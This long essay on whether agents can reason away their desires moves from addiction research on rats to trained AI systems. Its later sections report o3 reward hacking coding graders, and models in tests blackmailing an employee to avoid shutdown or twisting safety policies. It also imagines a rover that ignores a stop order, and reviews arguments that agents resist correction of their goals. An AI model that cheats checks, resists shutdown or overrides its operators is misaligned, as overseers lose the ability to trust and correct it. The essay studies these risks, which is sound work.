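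Berridge and Terry Robinson developed this idea into a theory of addiction. On their account, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more sensitive to drugs and to the cues that go with them. An addict can therefore "want" the drug more and more without getting more pleasure from it.

The pull of a cue also depends on the state of the body. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, this part of the theory builds on work by the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Food and its cues attract a hungry animal much more strongly than a full one. The garlic lover might walk past the same restaurant after lunch without trouble.

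Berridge and Mike Robinson tested how quickly a change in the body can affect wanting. They taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, a liquid as salty as the Dead Sea would follow. The rats found the taste disgusting and came to dislike the lever. The researchers then made the rats severely short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found the liquid disgusting.

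*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* offers a mathematical account of such changes. In a simplified form suitable for salt, it is

pull of the cue = r + log κ

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to expect, and κ represents its bodily state. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the pull equals the learned reward. Suppose a rat has learned a value of −2 for the salty liquid. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, the pull becomes −2 + 3 = 1 and the rat approaches the lever, although the learned value is still −2. The model has to add the effect of bodily state in this case, because multiplying −2 by 20 would make the lever even more repulsive.

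The salt experiment is hard to reconcile with the 2004 version of Pollock's explanation. The rats had no conditioned liking for salt, so a failure to override one can't explain why they approached the lever. But *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that salt deficiency makes animals like the taste of salt as well as want it. The rats would probably have enjoyed the liquid, so the experiment doesn't show an animal wanting something it wouldn't like, and by Pollock's standard their new desire was a good one.

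The result also seems to conflict with incentive learning, as *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* observes. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to taste food in their new bodily state before they changed how hard they worked for it, but the salt-deprived rats responded at once. The two experiments may have measured different things, since the salt-deprived rats were drawn to a cue and the other rats were working for an outcome. A cue's pull may change as soon as the body does, while the value an animal uses to choose its actions changes only after a taste. An agent could then value the same thing in two conflicting ways, as the garlic lover seems to.

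Stronger evidence that wanting can separate from liking comes from *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020). The researchers used light to activate neurons in the central amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and motivation. In some rats, they did this whenever the animal encountered a rod that gave it a painful shock. These rats kept returning to the rod and shocking themselves, and they also pursued cues associated with the shock. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued only that reward.

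The stimulation might have changed how the shock felt, or the rats might have returned because the stimulation itself was pleasant. But in a fear-learning task, the same kind of stimulation made rats more defensive, so it doesn't seem to be pleasant in every setting. The experiment shows that activity in this part of the brain can make an animal pursue something harmful, but not how often this happens without artificial stimulation.

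Berridge and colleagues had earlier found liking without wanting. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain areas stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them. But they still licked their lips as healthy rats do when sugar was put in their mouths. This is an extreme version of Pollock's trouble with skiing.

Edmund Rolls is sceptical of a sharp division between wanting and liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his theory that the same specification of a reward explains both why an animal works for it and what the animal feels when it arrives. Genes then have to specify each goal only once, which is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together most of the time. But evolution could have produced a system that usually keeps them together and still fails in particular cases, such as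 after heavy drug use.

If Berridge is right, we should revise Pollock's view that desires work like predictions of liking. Giving the garlic lover a better forecast of how the dish will taste needn't change his craving, because the craving wouldn't itself be a forecast. But Berridge's theory fits the 2008 version of Pollock's explanation fairly well. A built-in system that makes an animal pursue something as soon as it meets a cue, without reasoning, closely resembles an optative disposition.

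Berridge's theory also suggests an explanation for the skiing case that Pollock's doesn't. Wanting responds to cues, and the belief that skiing is enjoyable may be a poor cue. Pollock worked in Tucson, Arizona, where he would rarely have seen snow or people carrying skis. If this is the explanation, he should have wanted to ski much more when he was in the queue for the lift, but he doesn't report whether he did.

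### Getting onto the slopes

Someone who can't reason themselves into or out of a desire can still use reasoning to work around the problem. In *Epistemology*, a set of answers to five questions, Pollock writes that when we realise we have violated a norm of rational thought, we are moved to correct our thinking, which he regards as a fact about how human beings work. His own failure to want to ski could therefore make him want to do something about it, even if it doesn't make him want to ski.

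The philosopher Tom Christiano suggested to Pollock that people sometimes use indirect means to get themselves to want things. If a friend proposes a ski trip, Pollock can agree to go, knowing that he won't want to disappoint the friend when the day comes. That desire will get him onto the slopes, and then he will enjoy himself. Suppose his desire to stay at home has a strength of 3 and he has no desire to ski. Without the promise, he will stay at home. If he has made the promise and his desire to keep it has a strength of 4, he will go. Sinhababu could accept this example, because Pollock's reasoning starts from a desire he already has.

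The garlic lover needs to weaken his desire or keep it from arising. If the smell triggers it, he can choose his meal before he leaves home or sit well away from the kitchen. Eating something beforehand should also help, because food cues are more tempting when people are hungry. If he does smell the dish, he can wait a few minutes before ordering, since people override trained responses better when they have time.

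To change the disposition itself, he could order a small portion and pay attention to how it tastes and how he feels afterwards. Research on incentive learning suggests that this may work better than thinking about the dish, and Bouton's results suggest doing it in the restaurant where the craving occurs. Both ideas are extrapolated, mostly from experiments on rats. If the small portion tasted good and caused no stomach ache, it would strengthen the desire.

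Repeated experience may change Pollock's desires less. He had already enjoyed skiing many times without coming to want the next trip, so he might need his friend to ask again every winter.

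## Do trained AI systems revise their desires by reasoning?

The garlic lover knows he will regret the dish and still wants it. Before asking whether a language model is ever in the same position, we need some reason to think it wants anything.

### Does a language model have desires?

On Pollock's definition, a desire encodes a goal and starts planning for it. This doesn't require a feeling, so a machine could meet the definition fairly easily. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which are programs that use a language model to write down beliefs, goals and plans and then act on them. Suppose such an agent runs the rover, and its notes include the line "map the crater before the dust season". We can usually predict what it will do from this goal and its beliefs about the weather, as we would with a person. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires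 on a wide range of theories. A psychofunctionalist, who identifies desires by the detailed workings psychologists find in humans, might disagree because a language agent works so differently inside.

Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* looks instead at how a system learned. It argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, which copy correct examples, are not. Both kinds learn to respond differently to different inputs, but reinforcement learning also takes account of what an output leads to. A rover could therefore learn to drive uphill because the view from the top helps it find a charger. A model that learns only to predict existing text can't learn in this way, because its guesses don't change how the text continues.

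By this criterion, a language model that has only learned to predict text isn't an agent, but it may become one when developers reward it for completing long tasks. Being an agent is not quite the same as having desires. According to Butlin, desires function partly to motivate action in combination with beliefs, and reward training could plausibly produce states with that function.

The abstract of a talk called *Desire homuncularism* proposes a stricter test, that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones. It suggests that the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and perhaps modern language models, lack these simpler desires. AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement, so it should count as an agent on Butlin's account, but on the talk's view it doesn't really care whether it wins. Pollock similarly thinks that, in human development, abstract things acquire value through a chain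 that starts with hunger and pain.

Another doubt is whether the desires belong to the model or to a character it is writing. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the text given to a model constrains the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author, and the model continues the text as that author would. A model given the first page of a miser's diary will write like a miser, but this doesn't make the model greedy. Later training weakens this objection by making one character, the assistant, much more likely than the others, but the model can still switch to another character.

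It seems reasonable to say a model desires something if a goal guides its behaviour even when circumstances change. Højmark and colleagues looked for a desire in this sense in their experiments on whether models side with graders or users. But Pollock's test for whether a desire is mistaken also requires liking, and nobody has established that a language model likes or dislikes its situation. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad, and asks what features a state would need to represent things this way.

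When a model judges that it shouldn't do something, it may be applying a standard it learned in training, such as what the user wants or what is ethical, rather than predicting whether it would like the result. This makes it harder to tell whether the model has broken one of Pollock's rules.

### Cheating that the model can recognise

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models cheated on programming tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated. The code also interfered with the timing, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

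On a different task, METR told o3 beforehand to use the intended method, or not to cheat, but these instructions made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists do research with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. People doing METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could see all the scoring code. METR suggests that seeing the code may have prompted o3 to think of exploiting it. If so, the code worked somewhat like the rover's blue light.

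METR asked o3 about the user's intention after o3 had produced its plan, so o3's answers don't show that it had already judged that the user didn't want it to cheat when it decided to do so. The instructions not to cheat partly deal with this problem, but o3 might have regarded the task as a game in which clever tricks were allowed. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

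Even if o3 knew all along that the user would object, it may not have broken Pollock's rule. A burglar knows that the householder would object, but that doesn't mean he would be disappointed with what he stole. If training gave o3 a desire for high scores, cheating was a good way to satisfy it. METR's evidence shows that a model can understand what a user wants without wanting the same thing, which is worrying for the user but isn't irrational by the model's own standard.

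The problem continued after o3. CNA's October 2026 article *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

Before acting, models sometimes state an objection and then reject it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model in a fictional test that reads a company's emails and learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair. The model notes that using this information could count as blackmail, but decides that its main task of serving American interests is more important. Its action follows from its overall judgement, so the fault lies in how it weighed the considerations rather than in acting against its own conclusion.

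### Calculating one choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) describe a case closer to the garlic lover's in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Google's Gemma2 27B a set of buttons with unknown average payoffs and 50 presses in which to earn as much as possible. The model had to write out UCB, a standard method for this problem, do the calculation and then act on it. UCB scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses that button more often. This makes the player try unfamiliar buttons before settling on one.

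The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. But even when its calculation was correct, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time, and the button with the highest score overall only 21 per cent of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the first figure at 64 per cent.)

This looks like a fast preference for the familiar overriding an explicit conclusion, but the model might instead have failed to carry its calculation through to its answer. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. That result fits both explanations, because once every button has been tried, choosing a familiar one that has given high rewards is usually sensible. A preference for familiar buttons would therefore also have produced good results.

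Training smaller versions of Gemma2 by reward on their own written reasoning made them explore more and choose better. Adding a reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons the model tried from 50 to 70 per cent. The models needed practice as well as the right argument, just as a person may need to eat a disappointing dish before they stop wanting it. Gemma2 is a small model from 2024, so we can infer little from its error rates about the much stronger models of 2026.

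In an experiment by Højmark and colleagues, training on documents gave o3 a new belief about its grader, and that belief made it keep its promises more often. Because the belief came from training, the experiment doesn't show that o3 could have changed its behaviour just by reasoning.

Reasoning can also protect a desire from criticism. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that some models reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Unlike Pollock's scientist, who protects his cherished theory by avoiding the argument, these models reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion.

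### What reasoning in a conversation leaves unchanged

Models also use reasoning to reject bad plans. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that was trained on examples of ethical advice and then given the test with Kyle. It considered five options, including blackmail, and decided to comply with the shutdown. It wrote that a conflict with its goals didn't entitle it to resist by unethical means.

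In Pollock's terms, the model rejected a plan and may have overridden a desire, but it didn't conclude that serving American interests was an unsuitable goal. Its reasoning also didn't change its weights, so if someone restarted the test, it would have to reason its way to rejecting the plan again.

A model with a notes file can save its conclusion and read it next time, much as the rover can store its belief that blue-lit chargers are no faster than others. The model loses this protection if the notes are lost.

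Changing the disposition itself normally requires further training. Developers might train the model on its own reasoning, but they decide which reasoning to use and when to stop. A person's desire can change while they reflect on it, whereas a language model typically reasons at one time and has its weights changed at another.

### Does later training remove a disposition or cover it?

If further training erased a model's old disposition, the model shouldn't return to it especially easily. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* by training the small models Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones.

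The models with the most safety training were the safest at first. But a few unsafe examples made their safety scores fall faster than those of models with less safety training, and they ended up less safe. The decline then slowed and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models first to continue film reviews positively and then to continue them negatively.

Ji and colleagues call this rebound, and explain it by comparing the amounts of data in different stages of training. They treat a model as a program for compressing text, and derive a rule that resembles the law for two springs joined end to end. A given disturbance changes how well the model fits each set of training data by an amount inversely proportional to the size of that set:

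size of dataset × change in fit = the same for each dataset

If a model has learned from 10,000 times as much ordinary text as safety data, then by this rule a little further training moves it 10,000 times as far from the safety data as from the ordinary text. The rule depends on simplifying assumptions about how text is distributed, so real models probably won't follow it exactly.

The researchers also tested whether models move back towards an earlier stage of training more easily than they move forwards. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, training backwards produced a lower error, though some differences were too small to mean much, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The rebound results are more persuasive. Rebound grew with both the size of the model, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the amount of text it was trained on. Ji and colleagues leave open whether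 it continues to grow in larger models.

Kutasov and colleagues found a related weakness in the much more capable Claude models. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, without the software tools that agents use. This had been enough for chatbots, but Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests where it acted as an agent. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that when researchers ran a reduced version of the training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

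Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model tends to fall back on what it learned from ordinary text. It may treat a test as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as an AI in such a story would. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Training can also hide a disposition by removing its most visible effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios similar to their tests. The model then did well on those tests, but it did no better on a broader set of checks that differed from its training. METR likewise warns that developers who penalise all the cheating they detect may teach a model to cheat in ways they can't detect, and cites evidence from OpenAI that this can happen.

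### How similar is this to an animal's relapse?

What Bouton's rats and Claude 4 learned was tied to the setting in which they learned it. The rats stopped fearing a tone in one box but feared it again in another, and Claude 4 behaved well in conversations but sometimes badly as an agent.

But the rat learned its fear, lost it, and then regained it. Claude 4 may never have lost its tendency to behave badly as an agent, because its safety training didn't cover that setting. It is more like a child who has been taught not to hit at school but whose parents have never told them not to hit at home.

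The rebound that Ji and colleagues found is closer to an animal relearning an extinguished response faster than it first learned it. Both suggest that some of the original learning survived. The rat's fear is a weaker comparison because it came back without another shock, whereas the models became unsafe only after training on unsafe examples.

Another difference is that an extinguished response can come back after a rest, but a model's weights don't change between training runs. A copy stored for a year would have the same dispositions at the end.

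These differences make it risky to borrow remedies from psychology, but both lines of research show that a disposition can survive when the usual tests no longer reveal it. To find out whether it has gone, a researcher needs to test the learner in new settings and see how easily the old behaviour returns.

### Teaching a model why

Developers have increasingly tried to teach models the reasons for good behaviour. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model learns from examples that contain reasoning about a written policy, followed by an answer. The aim is for the model to use the policy in its own reasoning.

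In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, replacing a list of separate principles. Anthropic now thinks that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways, because otherwise they may fail to apply the principles in unfamiliar situations. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Anthropic hopes that Claude will understand the relevant considerations well enough to construct any rules that Anthropic might have written.

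OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI says that the values were already in the document and that it reorganised them to explain why a model should act as it does.

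OpenAI's change may be smaller than it sounds. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values are still rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document and is exploring ways to train them to internalise it.

OpenAI's Model Spec discusses a problem that Pollock would recognise. A passage that thezvi quotes describes a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it on reflection. The model may raise this possibility, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of what the user would decide as the user's decision. Here the reasoning tests the user's desire, not the model's. A model that follows this approach gets many of its goals from what other people want, so even without likings of its own, it can discover that a goal is mistaken by learning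 that the user doesn't really want it.

### Does knowing the reasons change behaviour?

Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of reasons directly. They wrote scenarios in which an AI could achieve its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competing AI, and collected about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses. In another version, they prompted the model that wrote the responses to think about its values, which produced more explanation of why it was refusing. They then tested each trained model for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

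| Further training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | about 1% |

The first two kinds of example showed the same good choice, so copying the choice can't explain the difference between 15 and 3 per cent. The prompts may also have improved the responses in ways other than by adding reasons. But Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they used the same number of examples in each set, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain the difference.

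The last row provides the strongest evidence. In these training examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet the model behaved about as well in the tests as one trained on 28 times as much text about AIs resisting temptation. It had evidently learned something that applied to its own conduct as well as to other people's.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and discussing ethics was not enough by itself. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

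Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. Many of the stories described the characters' reasons and feelings. The training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though few of the stories related to blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Good dispositions can apparently persist too, at least when later rewards don't work against them.

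### The same cheese for different reasons

Li and colleagues showed that the reasons given to a model can determine which disposition it acquires from the same examples. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, by a concern for affordability. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences.

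The first model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As with inoculation prompting, how the models understood the examples changed what they learned from them.

The researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, an AI working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking private data or putting an employee in danger. They trained two Qwen models on documents about a set of principles, followed by ordinary conversations that fitted those principles. For comparison, they trained other copies on conversations with written reasoning, a method based on part of deliberative alignment:

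| Model | Before | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

These figures are rates of misbehaviour. With enough conversations, the comparison method did equally well on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may mainly help a model learn from fewer examples.

As well as forbidding harmful acts, the documents included an argument that fear of termination can distort a model's judgement, and used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to accept its replacement calmly. This comes close to Pollock's first rule, because the criticism applies to a desire as well as the actions it might cause. But we can't tell from improved behaviour whether the models stopped wanting to continue or only stopped acting on that desire.

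Li and colleagues compared three sets of principles with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second added explanations, and the third added detailed subrules of about the same total length. Both additions made the models behave better. Explanations did more to stop models from twisting their policies to justify harm, seemingly because a rule is harder to misread when its purpose is stated. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such twisting fell from 20 per cent with bare rules to 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations.

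Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. This limit matters because METR thinks o3 probably learned to cheat that way. A model might learn good reasons to be honest from documents, and later training might still reward it thousands of times for being dishonest.

### Would the model change its mind about Brie?

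Training a model on reasons clearly changes its behaviour, but that doesn't mean the model revises its desires by reasoning. The developers decide beforehand what it should want and choose the arguments, and training would adjust its weights whether or not the arguments were good. If they had written equally polished arguments for selfishness, the model might have become selfish.

Children also learn many of their values from explanations they are too young to judge. We can still say that an adult holds such a value for a reason if she would revise it on learning that the reason was false. By this standard, how a model acquired its disposition matters less than whether the model would now revise it in response to reasons.

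The evidence is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. A model could therefore know the reasons Claude is supposed to have without fully adopting them. But models that remembered more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they hadn't merely memorised it.

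The cheese experiment shows that a preference can spread to new cases where the same reason applies, but a mere association between cream cheese and low prices might produce the same result. A stricter test would be to tell the affordability model that Brie now costs less than cream cheese. If the model switched to Brie, its preference would depend on the reason. If it agreed that Brie was cheaper but still preferred cream cheese, it would be more like the rover that drives past a working charger to reach the blue light.

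## Should an artificial agent be able to reason away its built-in desires?

If the affordability model switched to Brie when the price fell, it would be revising a trained preference for a good reason. Designers might want an agent to revise its built-in desires for good reasons too. Whether this is wise depends on the standard the agent uses to judge those desires. Pollock's agent judges its desires by its own likings, so its revisions will serve its designers only if they gave it the right likings.

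### A default that outlives its purpose

Suppose engineers give the rover a desire to recharge whenever its battery falls below 20 per cent, because running any lower would damage the cells. Two years later they fit a battery that can safely fall to 5 per cent, but forget to change the desire. If each needless trip to the base lowers the rover's liking by 2 units and it makes 100 such trips a year, it loses 200 units a year until somebody notices. A rover that ends a desire once it judges the goal unsuitable could correct the mistake as soon as it read the new battery's manual.

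Mistakes like this are likely because designers must choose defaults before they know what the agent will encounter, and a built-in trigger has to be simple. The engineers can fix the desire themselves only if they discover the fault and can still reach the rover. The case for letting an agent revise its desires is therefore strongest when the agent works far from anyone who could repair it.

### An order to stop

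The engineers also give the rover a desire to stop whenever its operators send a certain radio signal. The rover doesn't need a concept of authority to have this desire, because the signal is as simple a trigger as the hawk's shadow is for the mouse.

One day the signal arrives while the rover is driving to a site it wants to map. Finishing the drive is worth 8 to the rover if the route is safe and −20 if there is a danger ahead, such as a hidden drop. Stopping is worth 0. The operators can often see dangers that the rover can't, so the signal is also evidence. If it raises the chance of danger to 0.5, the expected value of driving on is

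0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−20) = −6

The rover should stop, so its reasoning agrees with its default desire. But suppose the operators explain that they want to keep the ground ahead free of wheel tracks so that scientists can study it. The rover now puts the chance of danger at only 0.1:

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−20) = 5.2

Stopping is now the worse option by the rover's own standard. The rover concludes that stopping is an unsuitable goal, loses the desire to stop and drives across the site.

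The rover reasoned correctly from true beliefs. The fault is in its likings, which give no weight to undisturbed ground. Its desire to stop when ordered had made up for that omission and any other the operators noticed in time. The rover's likings were a better guide than its default desire to what the engineers wanted in the battery case, but a worse guide when it was ordered to stop. Pollock's rule doesn't distinguish the two cases.

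### Is Pollock's rational agent a monster?

Hitchcock makes three charges against Pollock's model, and all apply to the rover. He calls the model solipsistic because it doesn't provide for an agent to receive verbal input from others, speak to them or discuss anything with them. He calls it egoistic because its whole function is to make the world more to the agent's liking. And he calls it unsocial because the agent can't belong to a group that makes decisions together, such as a family, a professional association or a country.

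The charge of solipsism is the easiest to answer. OSCAR can treat a statement as a defeasible reason to believe something, much as it treats a percept, and the rover handled its maintenance notice in this way. To have a real discussion, the rover would also have to ask why it should stop, recognise the reply as an argument and perhaps answer it. Pollock would have to add these abilities, but they would fit easily into a design already based on arguments and defeaters. They wouldn't necessarily make the rover obey, however, since the operators' explanation led it to drive on.

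"Morally speaking," Hitchcock writes, "Pollock's 'rational agent' is a monster." He calls the model egoistic, but he doesn't mean that the agent's likings must be selfish. Most parents of a small baby would like their situation better if the baby was healthy, quite apart from their own convenience, and Pollock's agent could too. Hitchcock is concerned about a parent who doesn't care whether the baby is healthy or sick. This parent may have no false beliefs, so Pollock's theory gives us no grounds for criticising the indifference.

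Pollock could reply that he is explaining how agents evaluate things, and that morality is a separate subject. That would defend his theory, but it wouldn't help an engineer who has to deal with the agent's behavior. He could also propose building concern for others into the agent's likings, since he thinks people may have built-in responses to moral matters. The agent's concern for others would then depend on how well the designers did this, and Pollock considers it an open question how designers could meet specific objectives with "such crude conative tools".

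The charge that the model is unsocial is harder to answer. A team member will sometimes carry out a decision she voted against, without reopening the question every time it becomes inconvenient. Pollock's agent can adopt a plan of doing whatever the team decides, because it expects to like the results. But it has to be ready to drop any plan when it finds a better one, so it will keep cooperating only while its likings favor doing so. Pollock could make plans that an agent shares with others harder to reconsider. This would fit the idea of intentions he took from Bratman, who thinks people make plans partly to coordinate with one another. The agent would then sometimes keep to a plan it expected to like less than an alternative.

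### Protecting final goals

A well-known argument in AI safety seems to conflict with Pollock's rule, because it implies that a rational agent will try to keep its goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, which score outcomes by how much the system values them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. The changed agent would work against what the original wanted, so the original has a strong reason to prevent the change.

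In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns but to tend to preserve its final goals, which he calls goal-content integrity. In Pollock's agent, the closest thing to a final goal is the set of dispositions that determine what it likes. Even the desires Pollock calls primitive are more like subgoals, because a fully rational agent keeps them only while it expects to like the results. The two views are therefore compatible if the agent revises its desires freely but protects the dispositions that determine what it likes.

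This is the worst combination for the rover's operators, because the rover gives up its desire to stop, which was protecting the site, and keeps the likings that put the site at risk. If the operators try to add a liking for undisturbed ground, the rover can predict that the change would make it give up drives it now values, so it has a reason to resist.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. An agent might change a final goal to make its promises credible, to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about its goals, or to save storage space by deleting a part of the goal that it will rarely use. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Designers might be able to use this last exception. If the rover wanted to have whatever likings its operators would approve of after careful thought, it would have a reason to let them correct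 it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents whose desires are chosen at random, and finds that instrumental rationality still biases them towards preserving those desires. This is a weaker result than the claim that almost every advanced system can be expected to tend to preserve its goals.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to one of its ends.

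This shows that merely giving up a goal need not violate a rule about means. The argument is less convincing when the agent has to prepare for the change. If the rover decides at noon to run a program that will change its goals at one o'clock, it still has its old goals at noon and can foresee that the program will frustrate them. The argument also doesn't establish what real systems will do. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* suggests that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't.

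### Present or future utility function?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the effects of letting an agent change its own utility function depend heavily on how the agent evaluates its future. In the paper's model, an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and any of its actions can also replace its utility function. The paper compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. A realistic agent scores the whole future with its present function, and takes into account that a new function would change its behaviour. An ignorant agent also uses its present function, but assumes that modifying itself will not change how it acts.

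Suppose the rover discovers a command that would make its utility function return 1 in every situation. If it leaves the function alone, it will look after its battery and map the crater, for a utility of 0.6 a day. If it uses the command, it will have no reason to do either. Its original function would give the resulting days only 0.1 each, while the new function would give them 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady utility of u a day is worth u + 0.9u + 0.81u + …, which adds up to 10u. The three agents therefore value the two options as follows:

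| Agent | Keep the function | Replace the function | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. No policy is better for a hedonistic agent than switching to a utility function that always returns 1. A realistic agent that begins by choosing optimally will change itself only in ways that leave its later choices just as good by its original utility function. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, for example by driving into a rock that breaks its computer. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent using its present utility function won't modify itself if it makes only changes that strictly improve its prospects, a condition that Everitt and colleagues removed.

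The proofs assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, which real agents often won't. They also don't show that realistic agents are safe. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specify the first utility function incorrectly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

### Agents that alter their own likings

Pollock's formula for the value of a scenario makes his agent hedonistic in this sense, because it adds up how much the agent will like its situation at each later time, using whatever dispositions the agent has by then. A rover that followed the formula would have an excellent reason to make itself like everything if it found a way to do so. Pollock doesn't consider this possibility in *Evaluative Cognition*, where he assumes the agent's own structure is fixed.

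Omohundro describes a similar weakness in a chess robot that tries to maximise the number in an internal register of games won. A small program that increased the number would satisfy this goal better than playing chess. He recommends defining the robot's utility by what actually happens in the world. Pollock's correction for false beliefs partly does this. But the rewired rover can know exactly what it has done to itself, so the correction gives no reason to reject its contentment, just as it gave no reason to reject the drug that made people like whatever happened to them.

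Pollock could block this move by using the agent's present dispositions to evaluate its whole future:

scenario-value = ∫ L₀(s(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Here s(t) is the agent's situation at time t, and L₀ is how much the agent would like that situation if it had true beliefs about it and the same dispositions as at t₀. The revised agent would judge the rewired rover's future by its flat batteries and unmapped craters, much as a realistic agent does.

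The revised formula would also cover a gap in the theorem about realistic agents. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out a chess-playing agent altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The agent would keep its utility function but feed it false evidence. Pollock's correction for false beliefs addresses this kind of cheating, and holding the present dispositions fixed addresses changes to the likings themselves.

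However, it isn't always reasonable to judge a new life by old likings. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would replace a man's attachments, including his love of his family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking. He would be happy without the pill but would have more subjective well-being with it. Pollock's original formula implies that he should take it. The revised formula implies that he should probably refuse, and many people would sympathise with him. But it also implies that a man who enjoys humiliating people should refuse a pill that would make him enjoy their company, even if he would be happier afterwards.

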